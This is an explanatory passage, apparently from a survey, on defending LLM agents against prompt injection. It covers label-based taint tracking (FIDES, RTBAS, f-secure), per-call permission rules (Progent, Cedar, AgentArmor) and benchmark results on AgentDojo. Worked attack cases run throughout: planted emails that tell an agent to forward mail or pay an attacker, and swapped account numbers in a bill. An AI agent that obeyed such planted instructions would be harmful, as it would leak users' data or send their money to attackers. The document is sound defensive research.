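Labels have an order, written ⊑, that runs from less to more restrictive. "Trusted" comes below "untrusted", because a program can safely treat trusted data as untrusted but not the reverse. For confidentiality, a set of readers comes below any smaller set that it contains. If Ana, Ben and Carla may all read a document, showing it only to Ana and Ben is safe. Data may move up in this order, but not down unless a policy allows an exception.

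When a program combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label at least as restrictive as both. The *join*, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that meets this condition. Suppose an agent writes a single summary of a project plan and a supplier's email:

| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | trusted | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Supplier's email | untrusted | Ben, Carla, Dev |
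| Summary of both (the join) | untrusted | Ben, Carla |

The summary is untrusted because the supplier may have influenced it. Ana is not allowed to read it because it could reveal the email, and Dev is not allowed to because it could reveal the plan. The join takes the less trusted of the two integrity values and, for confidentiality, keeps only the readers in both sets. Computer scientists call a set of labels ordered this way a *lattice*, although the strict definition also requires a greatest label below any two, which FIDES does not need.

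Integrity labels can also be more detailed, listing everyone who may have written to a piece of data. The join of two such labels is the union of their lists, since anyone on either list may have influenced the result.

Some labels already exist. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that company mail servers mark outside messages as external and that office software lets companies classify documents by sensitivity. Other labels have to be guessed. Costa and colleagues assume that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although one of them may have shared it more widely. As in CaMeL, parts of one message can have different labels, because a mail server can authenticate the sender's address but the sender can write anything in the body.

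Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. *APPA* (2026), a later label-tracking system, lets developers begin with incomplete labels. It records unlabelled sources as unresolved until a check gives each one a label, within limits the developer set beforehand.

### How one email taints a conversation

The simplest way to add labels to an agent is to keep the usual loop and give the conversation a label of its own. Costa and colleagues call this the basic planner with taint tracking. *Taint* is the mark that untrusted or confidential data leaves on everything derived from it. The loop runs as follows:

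1. The developer's instructions and the user's request enter the conversation with the lowest label, trusted and readable by anyone.
2. The program sends the conversation to the model. The reply gets the label of the whole conversation, because any part of it may have influenced the reply.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get the same label. The program compares these labels with the policy for that tool and runs the tool only if the policy allows it.
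4. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read. Whatever the tool writes to storage gets this label as well.
5. The program adds the result to the conversation, raises the conversation's label to the join of its old label and the result's label, and returns to step 2.

Labels on stored data matter because an attack can pass through a file. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes a user who asks an agent to append a medical file from an outside database to an internal clinical file and send the result to a doctor. The user's own system creates the combined file, but it still contains the outsider's text. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for secrets. If one tool may send private data in a message and another labels all sent messages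 as public, an agent can remove the restriction on a secret by sending it to the user and reading it back.

Suppose a user asks the agent to look up a delivery date in the inbox and then book a van for Friday. The search returns four emails from colleagues and one from a stranger. At step 5, the label of the conversation changes to untrusted, and no later step changes it back. Every reply from the model is now untrusted, including the request to book the van, even though that request depends only on the user's words. If the booking tool accepts only trusted calls, the program blocks the booking, even if the stranger's email was an ordinary advertisement.

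The set of permitted readers shrinks in the same way. After the agent reads a few emails between different people, the user may be the only person permitted to read all of them, so the agent can no longer send anything to anyone else. Siddiqui and colleagues use the established term *label creep* for this gradual tightening, and *APPA* calls it collapse.

The cause is step 2, which treats the model as if it used everything it read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how to pass labels through language models as an open problem and says that, for now, a system has to assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. In an ordinary program, a tracker can detect that a variable plays no part in a calculation, but there is no reliable way to establish which parts of a language model's input affected a given word of its reply.

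### Hiding results in variables

FIDES avoids much of this label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. Before the program adds a tool result to the conversation, it checks the label of each part. If a part would raise the conversation's label, the program stores it in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name. The rest of the result stays visible.

For the five emails, the model might see the senders and dates in full but only a name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the stranger's text. FIDES hides only what would raise the label, whereas the Dual LLM pattern hides all untrusted results from the planning model. The model in FIDES therefore has more information to plan with, and the conversation remains trusted.

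The model can use a variable without seeing its contents. When it requests a tool call with a variable's name as an argument, the program looks up the stored value and passes it to the tool with its label. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels. Suppose a user asks the agent to send three emails to a colleague on Slack. The model asks to send the message in a trusted conversation and gives the variable holding the emails as the text, so the decision to send is trusted even though the text is not. A policy can require the decision and the recipient to be trusted and still accept untrusted text.

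Many tasks also require a model to read the hidden text, for instance to summarise it. FIDES has two tools for this. One sends a question and one or more variables to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the labels of the conversation and the variables, so a summary of untrusted emails is also untrusted. The other tool, *inspect*, puts the contents of a variable into the conversation so that the planning model can read them. This raises the conversation's label, which may prevent the agent from completing the rest of its task.

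In FIDES, the planning model chooses at each step whether to keep a text hidden or to read it and accept the consequences, whereas CaMeL's privileged model can never read untrusted data. This makes FIDES more flexible, but its protection depends more on the policies, because an injection can take over the planning model once the model reads a variable that contains it.

### Why a yes-or-no answer can be acceptable

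Some tasks need a decision based on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model has to learn whether there was such a request, but it does not need to read the emails. FIDES can handle the task in five steps:

1. The agent reads the emails, and FIDES hides their contents in a variable.
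2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting and requires a true-or-false answer.
3. The planning model inspects that answer.
4. If the answer is true, the planning model asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants, which remain in a second variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the second variable as its argument.

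The program enforces the answer's format through *constrained decoding*, which lets the quarantined model generate only tokens that fit the format. Even if an injection has taken over the quarantined model, the model can return only "true" or "false".

A true-or-false answer carries one bit of information, too little for a planted instruction, whereas free text could contain a complete one. Willison's exception for fixed categories relies on the same difference. FIDES builds it into the labels by adding the type of the data, and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

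true or false ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then allow a consequential action if the model has read an untrusted true-or-false answer, but refuse the same action if the model has read untrusted free text.

The attacker retains some influence. A false "true" in step 3 could make the agent create an event that nobody requested, and the details from step 4 could also be false. With a fixed list, the harm depends on the options. Costa and colleagues mention a list with scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker who controls the choice can have an email forwarded, so the developer should include only options that would be tolerable if an attacker picked them. Small answers also add up, because ten true-or-false answers allow 1,024 combinations.

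*SPA* (2026), a later system that checks a plan before running it, uses a stricter rule. Each step inside a conditional branch inherits the label of the branch's condition. If the condition depends on untrusted data, every action in the branch counts as untrusted, and the checker rejects any action whose tool policy requires trusted input. Under such a policy, it would reject the calendar event above.

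### Two policies applied to the email summary

Costa and colleagues build their rules from two basic policies. The policy on *consequential actions* allows a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The policy on *permitted readers* allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read that data.

In the earlier example, the user wants to send a manager a summary of recent project emails. The search might return two emails. One is a progress report from a colleague to the user and the manager. The other is the stranger's email, addressed only to the user, with the planted instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The join of their labels is untrusted, with the user as the only permitted reader.

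In the basic planner with taint tracking, both emails enter the conversation. If the model obeys the stranger, the attack fails because both policies block the call: the conversation is untrusted, and the stranger isn't allowed to read the colleague's report. If the model ignores the stranger and requests the call the user wanted, both policies block that too, so the user's task fails.

In FIDES, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the planning model passes it on as a variable. The call is trusted, but the summary is not, so the strict form of the consequential-actions policy still blocks the message. The permitted-readers policy also blocks it, because the stranger's email was not addressed to the manager. If the agent had summarised only the colleague's report, both policies would have allowed the message.

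Costa and colleagues loosened the rules for their evaluation so that tasks like this could succeed. Their version of the consequential-actions policy checks only the call and ignores the labels of its arguments. An email can be sent if it satisfies either policy. They reason that a request made in a trusted conversation reflects what the user wanted, so the user has in effect approved the disclosure. Their version of the permitted-readers policy also rejects outgoing text that contains an untrusted link, since links can leak private data.

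The table applies these looser rules to four possible calls.

| Call | Is the call trusted? | May the recipient read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the manager, with the emails still hidden | yes | no | allowed |
| Send the top message to the stranger, after inspecting his email | no | no | blocked |
| Send the stranger a copy of his own email, after inspecting only that email | no | yes | allowed unless it contains a link |
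| Send the summary to an address that the quarantined model took from an email | yes | no | allowed |

In the third case, the injection changes what the agent does, but the stranger learns nothing new. The permitted-readers policy on its own limits what an attacker can gain from an injection but does not prevent the injection.

The fourth case is more serious. It is the same attack as the one on Bob's document, and the looser rules would let it through because they ignore the labels of arguments. The evaluated policy for payments has the same weakness, since it checks whether the decision to pay was trusted but not where the account number came from. FIDES records the labels needed to block both attacks, and Costa and colleagues suggest a rule that requires a trusted recipient. This rule will also block some legitimate tasks, as in CaMeL.

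### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with three other designs on AgentDojo. The basic planner is an ordinary agent loop. The variable-passing planner hides untrusted results in variables but cannot inspect them. The tool filter uses a model at the start to select the tools the task needs, then removes the rest. Costa and colleagues tested every design except the tool filter both with and without policy checks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for all the main tests and measured task completion again with o1, an early reasoning model.

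In the security test with GPT-4o and no policies, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner, 20 against the tool filter, 21 against FIDES and none against the variable-passing planner. FIDES failed in those 21 cases because nothing stopped the planning model from inspecting a variable and acting on its contents. With policies on, no injection succeeded against any design.

This zero excludes three successes that AgentDojo's own scoring recorded against FIDES with policies on, which the researchers removed after examining them by hand. Some of the cases they removed across the designs were clear scoring errors, such as a tool call that counted as a success although the policy had blocked it. Whether others were successes depends on what counts as an attack. In one, an injection made the assistant recommend a particular destination to the user. FIDES does not try to prevent this because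 such a recommendation neither changes the agent's actions nor leaks data.

The labelling also favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but the developer of a real system does not know in advance where attacks will come from. The attacks also followed a fixed template and, as in the tests of CaMeL, rarely tried to falsify a tool call's arguments. The result shows that FIDES enforces its policies as intended on these tasks, but it is weak evidence of how FIDES would perform against an attacker who looks for gaps in the labels or the policies.

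The next table gives the percentage of tasks each design completed when there was no attack. The figures are unweighted averages over AgentDojo's four settings, calculated from the published results.

| Planner | GPT-4o, policies off | GPT-4o, policies on | o1, policies off | o1, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3 | 41.9 | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| Variable-passing | 46.5 | 45.9 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
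| FIDES | 60.6 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

With policies on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Both designs enforce the same rules, so the gain comes from hiding data in variables. It was largest in the Slack setting, where the policies cut the basic planner's completion rate with GPT-4o from 93.3% to 20.0%, while FIDES still completed 47.6%. Travel was the exception, because many tools there may run in an untrusted conversation as long as no private data leaks. The policies therefore didn't lower the basic planner's completion rate, and FIDES only made the tasks harder.

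Costa and colleagues also report that, with policies off, the variables and the quarantined model reduce completed tasks by 6.3% with o1. With GPT-4o, the loss was 23.7%, because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. The loss is larger with policies on. Replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES, policies included, lowers the share of tasks completed from 84.0% to 60.8% with o1 and from 84.3% to 50.0% with GPT-4o.

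Many of the remaining tasks failed because the policy is designed to block them. In the banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file, reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks any payment. Other failures were avoidable, such as when the agent tainted the conversation by requesting a list of Slack channels it didn't need.

The completion scores also include some lucky guesses. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the transactions' dates and amounts but not their descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password, which broke no policy because the agent had seen only trusted data. The variable-passing planner also benefited from guessing, for example when it recommended a well-rated hotel without having seen the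 ratings. The planner's score was much lower with o1, probably because o1 more often followed the instruction to stop when it needed hidden information.

This evaluation did not include FIDES's enforced output formats, since Costa and colleagues considered them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. It therefore did not measure how many more tasks true-or-false answers would allow, or how well attackers could exploit those answers.

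GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024. Newer models probably handle variables better, as the change from GPT-4o to o1 suggests, and should fail fewer tasks because of confusion, but the policies will still forbid just as many tasks. The choice of benchmark may also have helped FIDES. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks favour defences that keep outside content from the model, because the user's request usually specifies the task in full. They tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds, and none combined strong security with high utility and low delay.

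### Other ways to pass labels through a model

FIDES still gives each reply the label of the whole conversation, but it keeps untrusted data out of that conversation. Other systems differ in what they let the planning model read and in how they calculate the label of its reply.

**Keeping all untrusted results from the planner.** Wu and colleagues' f-secure design came before FIDES and is stricter. A planning model produces one structured step at a time, and a separate rule-based executor carries it out. The executor can start a fresh model for a job such as summarising a file. A security monitor stores the result and gives the planner only a reference to it. If the planner tries to load the result, the monitor checks its label and blocks the request if the result is untrusted. The planner can still adjust its plan to trusted results, which CaMeL's fixed program cannot do, but f-secure has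 no equivalent of FIDES's option to inspect a variable and accept the higher label.

Costa and colleagues argue that the implementation nevertheless lets untrusted data influence the plan indirectly. In the published design, this may happen, for example, when a step fails and the planner generates a new one. An attacker who can make a step fail can therefore affect what happens next, though the influence is small, comparable to that of a true-or-false answer.

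**Dropping inputs that made no difference.** Siddiqui and colleagues try to give the reply a less restrictive label by finding out which documents it needed. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns one reliable page and one unreliable page with the same information. A cautious system would label the answer untrusted, although the reliable page was enough. Their method works in four steps:

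1. The model answers the question with all the documents in view.
2. The program removes the documents above some lower label, here the unreliable page, and measures how likely the model now finds the same answer.
3. If the answer has become only slightly less likely, within a tolerance λ, the program accepts the lower label.
4. The model answers again with only the remaining documents, and the program returns this second answer with the lower label.

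In symbols, the program accepts a lower label L′ for a question x and an answer y if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

where C is the full set of documents, C′ contains only those with a label at or below L′, and U is higher the better the model predicts the answer.

The last step makes the method safe because the model writes the final answer without access to the removed documents. The test in steps 2 and 3 can be wrong, and an attacker may deliberately mislead it. A mistake can make the answer worse, but it cannot cause the model to use an untrusted document in an answer labelled trusted. The attacker may still influence which label the program chooses, which again gives him a small indirect effect.

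Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on models from Meta's Llama 2 family. In an artificial test with 14 documents per question, it identified exactly the right combinations of documents for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one. On pairs of news articles, with all relevant articles available, the method lowered the label in 57% of the possible cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. For agents, they report a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases, but that test had only 40 hand-written conversations, of which 20 left room for improvement.

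The number of extra model calls depends on how many different labels there are. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", one comparison is enough, but labels that specify detailed sets of readers can require many more.

**Choosing the relevant text before the model replies.** RTBAS, developed by Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to avoid these repeated comparisons. Before each reply, a *screener* selects the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step. The program takes the join of their labels and blanks out everything with a more restrictive label. The model then replies using what is left. If the resulting tool call violates a policy, the program asks the user to confirm it.

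Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a separate language model that receives the conversation in numbered sections and lists the relevant ones. The second uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The agent drafts a reply, a small open model calculates the scores for that draft, and a trained classifier predicts which parts of the input the draft depended on. In testing, the classifier was right 81% of the time.

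As in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, the screener's errors do not undermine the label, although an error rate of 19% would be unacceptable in a filter. If the screener wrongly leaves out an untrusted email, the program removes that email before the model replies, so the agent may lack information it needs. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the label rises and the program may ask the user for an unnecessary confirmation.

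On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. In one test case, it did not track a possible injection in text labelled as the user's own. Zhong and colleagues present this as a limitation of all such systems, whose guarantees depend on accurate labels.

RTBAS's headline loss of less than 2% of completed tasks was measured under attack, when the attacks also disrupted the unprotected agent. Without attacks, completed tasks fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. In the Slack setting, RTBAS completed only 22% of tasks with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener. The test skipped every suspicious call instead of asking a user, so an attentive user could have enabled the agent to complete some of these tasks. On banking tasks, screening before every reply roughly doubled the running time and raised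 the average cost from 1.5 cents to 3.2 cents with the language-model screener and 2.8 cents with the attention screener.

In a separate test with 37 tasks involving private data, the language-model screener asked for an unnecessary confirmation in 8% of cases, compared with 30% for an agent that asked before every call. The screener failed to ask when it should have in 11% of cases.

Some confirmations are unavoidable however well the screener works. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted website, so the purchase depends on untrusted data even when nobody has tampered with the recipe. RTBAS shows the user the proposed purchase and lets them decide.

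## Permission rules checked at each tool call

CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS change how an agent works by hiding text from the planning model or making it write a program. A simpler kind of control layer leaves the planning alone. The agent may read and propose anything, and the layer checks each proposed tool call against a list of rules before running it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a layer, which sits between an existing agent and its tools. It treats the agent as a black box, so a user can use it with a product whose code they cannot change.

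### A rule for a payment tool

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare a number with a limit, require a particular value or one from a list, or test text against a pattern.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's rent, at most $1,200, to the account LANDLORD-01. In a slightly simplified version of Progent's notation, a suitable rule is:

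```
allow send_money when { recipient == "LANDLORD-01", amount <= 1200 }
```

When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It selects the rules for that tool and puts those that forbid calls before those that allow them.
2. It inserts the call's arguments into each rule's conditions and stops at the first rule whose conditions all hold.
3. If that rule allows the call, the call runs unchanged. If the rule forbids it, Progent carries out the rule's *fallback* instead.
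4. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

While looking up the exact rent, the agent might read an email with a planted instruction to send $50 to another account. The rule separates the two payments:

| Proposed call | Recipient condition | Amount condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,150 to LANDLORD-01 | holds | holds | runs |
| $50 to ACCOUNT-77 | fails | holds | blocked |

Progent never examines the email, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

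A fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent an error message. By default, Progent sends a message that gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's task. An agent that has followed the planted instruction can therefore still pay the rent.

The rule applies to each call separately, so ten payments of $1,200 to the landlord would all satisfy it unless something removed the permission after the first.

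### How the rules change during a task

The request to pay the rent contains everything the rule needs, but many requests do not. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email, and nobody knows in advance which tools the list will require. Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, then revise it during the task:

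1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read emails, look up the account and post a message.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, `alice`. The model restricts posting to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent posts the summary as planned.

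The model that revises the policy reads tool results, so an injection can mislead it too. Progent therefore checks each revision with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver tests whether a proposed policy P′ meets the condition

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, Progent applies the change automatically. The restriction to `alice` narrows the policy in this way. Any other change counts as an *expansion* and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

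The solver cannot determine whether an expansion is legitimate. The to-do list and the planted instruction both arrive by email, and both require a tool that the current policy forbids. Progent lets the developer or user choose whether to deny all expansions, approve all of them, apply separate rules to particular tools, or ask a person. Developers can also write fixed bans that no generated rule can override.

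*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent because an injection could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver now detects such an update, but whether Progent rejects it depends on the approver.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools and set no manual bans.

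| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion denied | slightly below 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline 1.0% result does not depend on the guarantee, because the approver accepted everything and so never stopped an expansion. It mainly reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies for this benchmark. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before any outside text could reach it. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who refuses unrestricted payments and recognises a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer would have had little to check.

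Attacks aimed at the model that updates the rules raised the success rate only slightly, even when Progent approved every expansion. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped these too.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserves utility, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a larger loss. In *AGENTARMOR*, they tested an earlier version of Progent on AgentDojo and found that it reduced completed tasks from 73% to 64% when there was no attack. With Progent in place, 2% of attacks succeeded.

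The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues includes a harder test, AgentPI, in which the agent must choose its actions based on what it finds. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent protected by Progent completed fewer than 30% of these tasks. It also ran about a fifth faster than the unprotected agent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. A policy written from the user's request is least useful for this kind of task, because the request does not specify which calls the agent will need.

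### A permitted call with the attacker's account number

In the rent example, the user supplied the account number. Suppose instead the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has replaced the account number in that file with his own. The request contains no account number, so the first policy must handle an unknown recipient.

The initial rule might allow payments up to a certain amount to anyone. After the agent opens the file, the model restricts the rule to the account number it finds there, which is the attacker's. Progent applies the change without asking for approval because it narrows the rule. The new rule then allows the payment to the attacker.

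The first policy might instead allow no payments until the agent has found the account number. Adding the number then expands the policy, and a person may have to approve the change. A wrong number may look just as plausible to that person as the correct one.

Progent checks the account number against a rule but, unlike CaMeL's capabilities and FIDES's labels, does not record where the number came from. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. In the AgentPI tests, Progent stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch the agent to a different tool, but it was little better than no defence against attacks that changed an argument of the expected call.

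*CapLite* (2026) adds a check on where argument values come from. It uses each tool's description to identify the arguments that determine where money or data goes, or what the call affects. In any call that changes something, the values of these arguments must appear in the user's request, or the user must confirm them. An audit of 25,452 logged test runs found no call that broke this rule. Injected text can still change dates and the agent's final answer. For the altered bill, CapLite would ask the user to confirm the account number, so the payment would be safe only if the user noticed it was wrong.

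### Who or what supplies the rules

Developers can write rules in advance, or a model can generate them from each request, as in Progent. AgentArmor, built by Wang, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, uses the record of a run to check whether a call satisfies its rules.

| Source | What has to be trusted | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | their knowledge of every tool and task | the same gap is open in every run until someone corrects the rule |
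| A model reading the user's request | its understanding of the request, and whoever approves later changes | the agent has too much or too little permission for that task |
| The record of the run | the model that infers what caused each call, and the stored facts about tools and data | an injected call can pass as the user's own |

In September 2026, specialists at Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance for companies that run agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they regard *default deny* at the tool call as the most important design pattern for agent security. Under default deny, which Progent and CaMeL both use, the control layer refuses every call that no rule expressly allows, even while an injection is misleading the model.

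The AWS guidance recommends two general policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, for applying such rules at scale. A policy engine takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. AWS has a commercial interest in recommending Cedar, since it developed Cedar and sells a service for agents that relies on it. The guidance also recommends referring high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is.

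Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes software that uses Cedar to treat each tool call as an access request. The user is the requester, the tool's name is the action, and the arguments are facts that Cedar's rules can test. If the software cannot identify the user, it denies every call.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop's customer service agent. One rule permits refunds below $500, and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, regardless of the order of the rules.

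Developers can easily make mistakes in such rules. In one of AWS's examples, a customer has to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, so the rule permits nothing. In another, an order has to contain at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so the rule permits everything.

In a third example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and a developer narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 such products. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis tool converts rules into formulas and detects all three problems.

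The tool cannot check whether a rule matches what the company intended. A rule that sets the refund limit at $500 is still consistent, even if the limit should have been $50. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based layer, likewise notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

A rule can also be correct and still allow attacks, because it has to cover every task. An office assistant needs permission to send email for some requests. If it keeps that permission while summarising unread mail, an injected instruction can make it email data out.

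*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an instruction to send money elsewhere. The agent obeyed the instruction, but a general payment rule blocked the transfer because the user had not named the recipient and the account had never paid them before. The rule would have allowed the transfer if the account had paid the recipient before, and it would also block payment of an honest bill from a new supplier.

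### When a model writes the rules

A model can generate a policy that closely fits one task, but it can also write a valid rule with the wrong meaning. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured such errors in general access control, without agents. When a model had one attempt to translate each policy into the language of Open Policy Agent, it mistranslated 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something. Often it set the default to "deny" but left out the rule that should have prohibited the action.

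That mistake does less harm in a system like Progent, which blocks any call that no rule allows. But this default does not help when a rule that allows something is missing a condition. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depended on who owned a record. In another typical error, it turned permission for "the assigned nurse" into permission for every nurse.

AWS also lets developers describe rules in ordinary language and has a model translate them into Cedar. Its software checks that the tools and arguments exist, runs the analysis tool, and returns any errors to the model for correction. This catches contradictions but cannot reliably find a condition the developer forgot to include.

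*Environment Steering* (2026) generates rules for each task. The first ten sets were corrected by hand, some of these were used as examples for the model, and the later sets were checked manually. The paper acknowledges that some rules may still be too strict, too loose or missing. Checking rules by hand is practical for a benchmark but not for an assistant that needs a new policy for every request.

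### AgentArmor and the record of a run

AgentArmor does not have to predict which tools a task will need. Before each tool call runs, it examines how the agent came to propose it:

1. Software turns the prompts, tool calls and results so far into a graph, a map of items and the links between them.
2. A language model infers which earlier text led the agent to choose the tool and which text supplied each argument. The software adds these links to the graph.
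3. A registry supplies facts about the tools and data, including effects that the record does not show, such as a folder that a download creates.
4. Each item gets a low, medium or high level of integrity and of confidentiality. Known levels come from the registry and spread along the links, and an item with several sources gets the join of their levels, as in FIDES.
5. Ordinary code compares these levels with the rules and stops the run if the call breaks one.

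In the worked example, a user asks for emails from Alex, and one of them contains an instruction to pay Alex $10. The agent proposes the payment. The model links the email search to the user's request but the payment to that email, so the payment's arguments have low integrity. AgentArmor blocks the call because this agent's rule for payments requires high integrity.

The payment rule in this example existed before the run, and the record supplied only the facts needed to apply it. This works well as long as the model draws the links correctly. RTBAS can tolerate its screener's mistakes because it removes text before the agent replies, whereas AgentArmor looks for the causes of an action after the agent has read everything. If AgentArmor's model wrongly links the payment to the user's request, the payment is given high integrity and goes through. Wang and colleagues at ByteDance acknowledge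 that attackers could exploit such errors.

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3% and the task completion rate from 73% to 72%. In the same comparison, CaMeL allowed no successful attacks but completed only 48% of tasks. AgentArmor also offers a weaker guarantee than CaMeL. The completion rates come from runs without attacks. When AgentArmor detects an attack, it ends the whole run, so the user's task fails.

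Most of the attacks AgentArmor missed came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. AgentArmor can be set to accept such delegation, which lets more attacks through, or to reject it, which blocks more legitimate tasks.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule produces the same decision for the same facts, however persuasive the surrounding text. Some defences instead use another model to check whether a call looks appropriate. Task Shield, one of the systems in the AgentPI tests, checks whether each action serves the user's request. This took about three times as long as running the agent alone. None of the tested defences handled altered arguments well.

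A model judge that reads text from an attacker can also fall for an injection. Giving it structured facts instead of raw text helps. *ToolGuardian* tested a judge that received facts in a standard format, explicit policy guidance and a fixed form for its answer. The results were encouraging, but the paper still found model judges less convincing than fixed rules as the only safeguard.

Systems often combine the two kinds of check. In Progent, ordinary software matches tool calls against the rules and compares the policies, but a model writes both. In AgentArmor, the final check is fixed, but a model supplies some of the facts it relies on. An ordinary AgentDojo score does not measure how much protection the fixed parts provide, because an attack also counts as unsuccessful when the agent ignores it.

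*Sapien* (2026), another policy engine, has a stricter test. The test assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and that every check by a model passes. It also assumes that any part of a rule the system fills in later, from data the attacker may have altered, permits everything. It then checks whether any sequence of allowed calls would achieve the attacker's goal.

Progent with automatic approval would do badly on this test, because an attacker who controlled the model that updates the rules could obtain any permission the fixed bans did not rule out. With automatic denial, the agent could never gain permissions beyond the first policy. In the rent example, even a fully hijacked agent could pay only the landlord, and no more than $1,200 at a time.

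## Simpler limits on agents and what products use

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent examine individual tool calls in detail. Developers can get some of the same protection with little extra software by building an agent that cannot do much harm once it has read untrusted data. However, such an agent can only do the kinds of work its developer planned for.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They describe six ways to build narrower agents that could be both useful and safe. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

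The strictest design is the *action-selector* pattern. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Text planted in the order data has no effect because the model doesn't read it. But the agent cannot answer questions about the order or choose a second step based on the result of the first, and it fails on any request the developer did not foresee.

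In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a tool call or change the recipient, whose address is already in the plan, but it can still change the content of the email. The agent also cannot change its plan when a result is unexpected.

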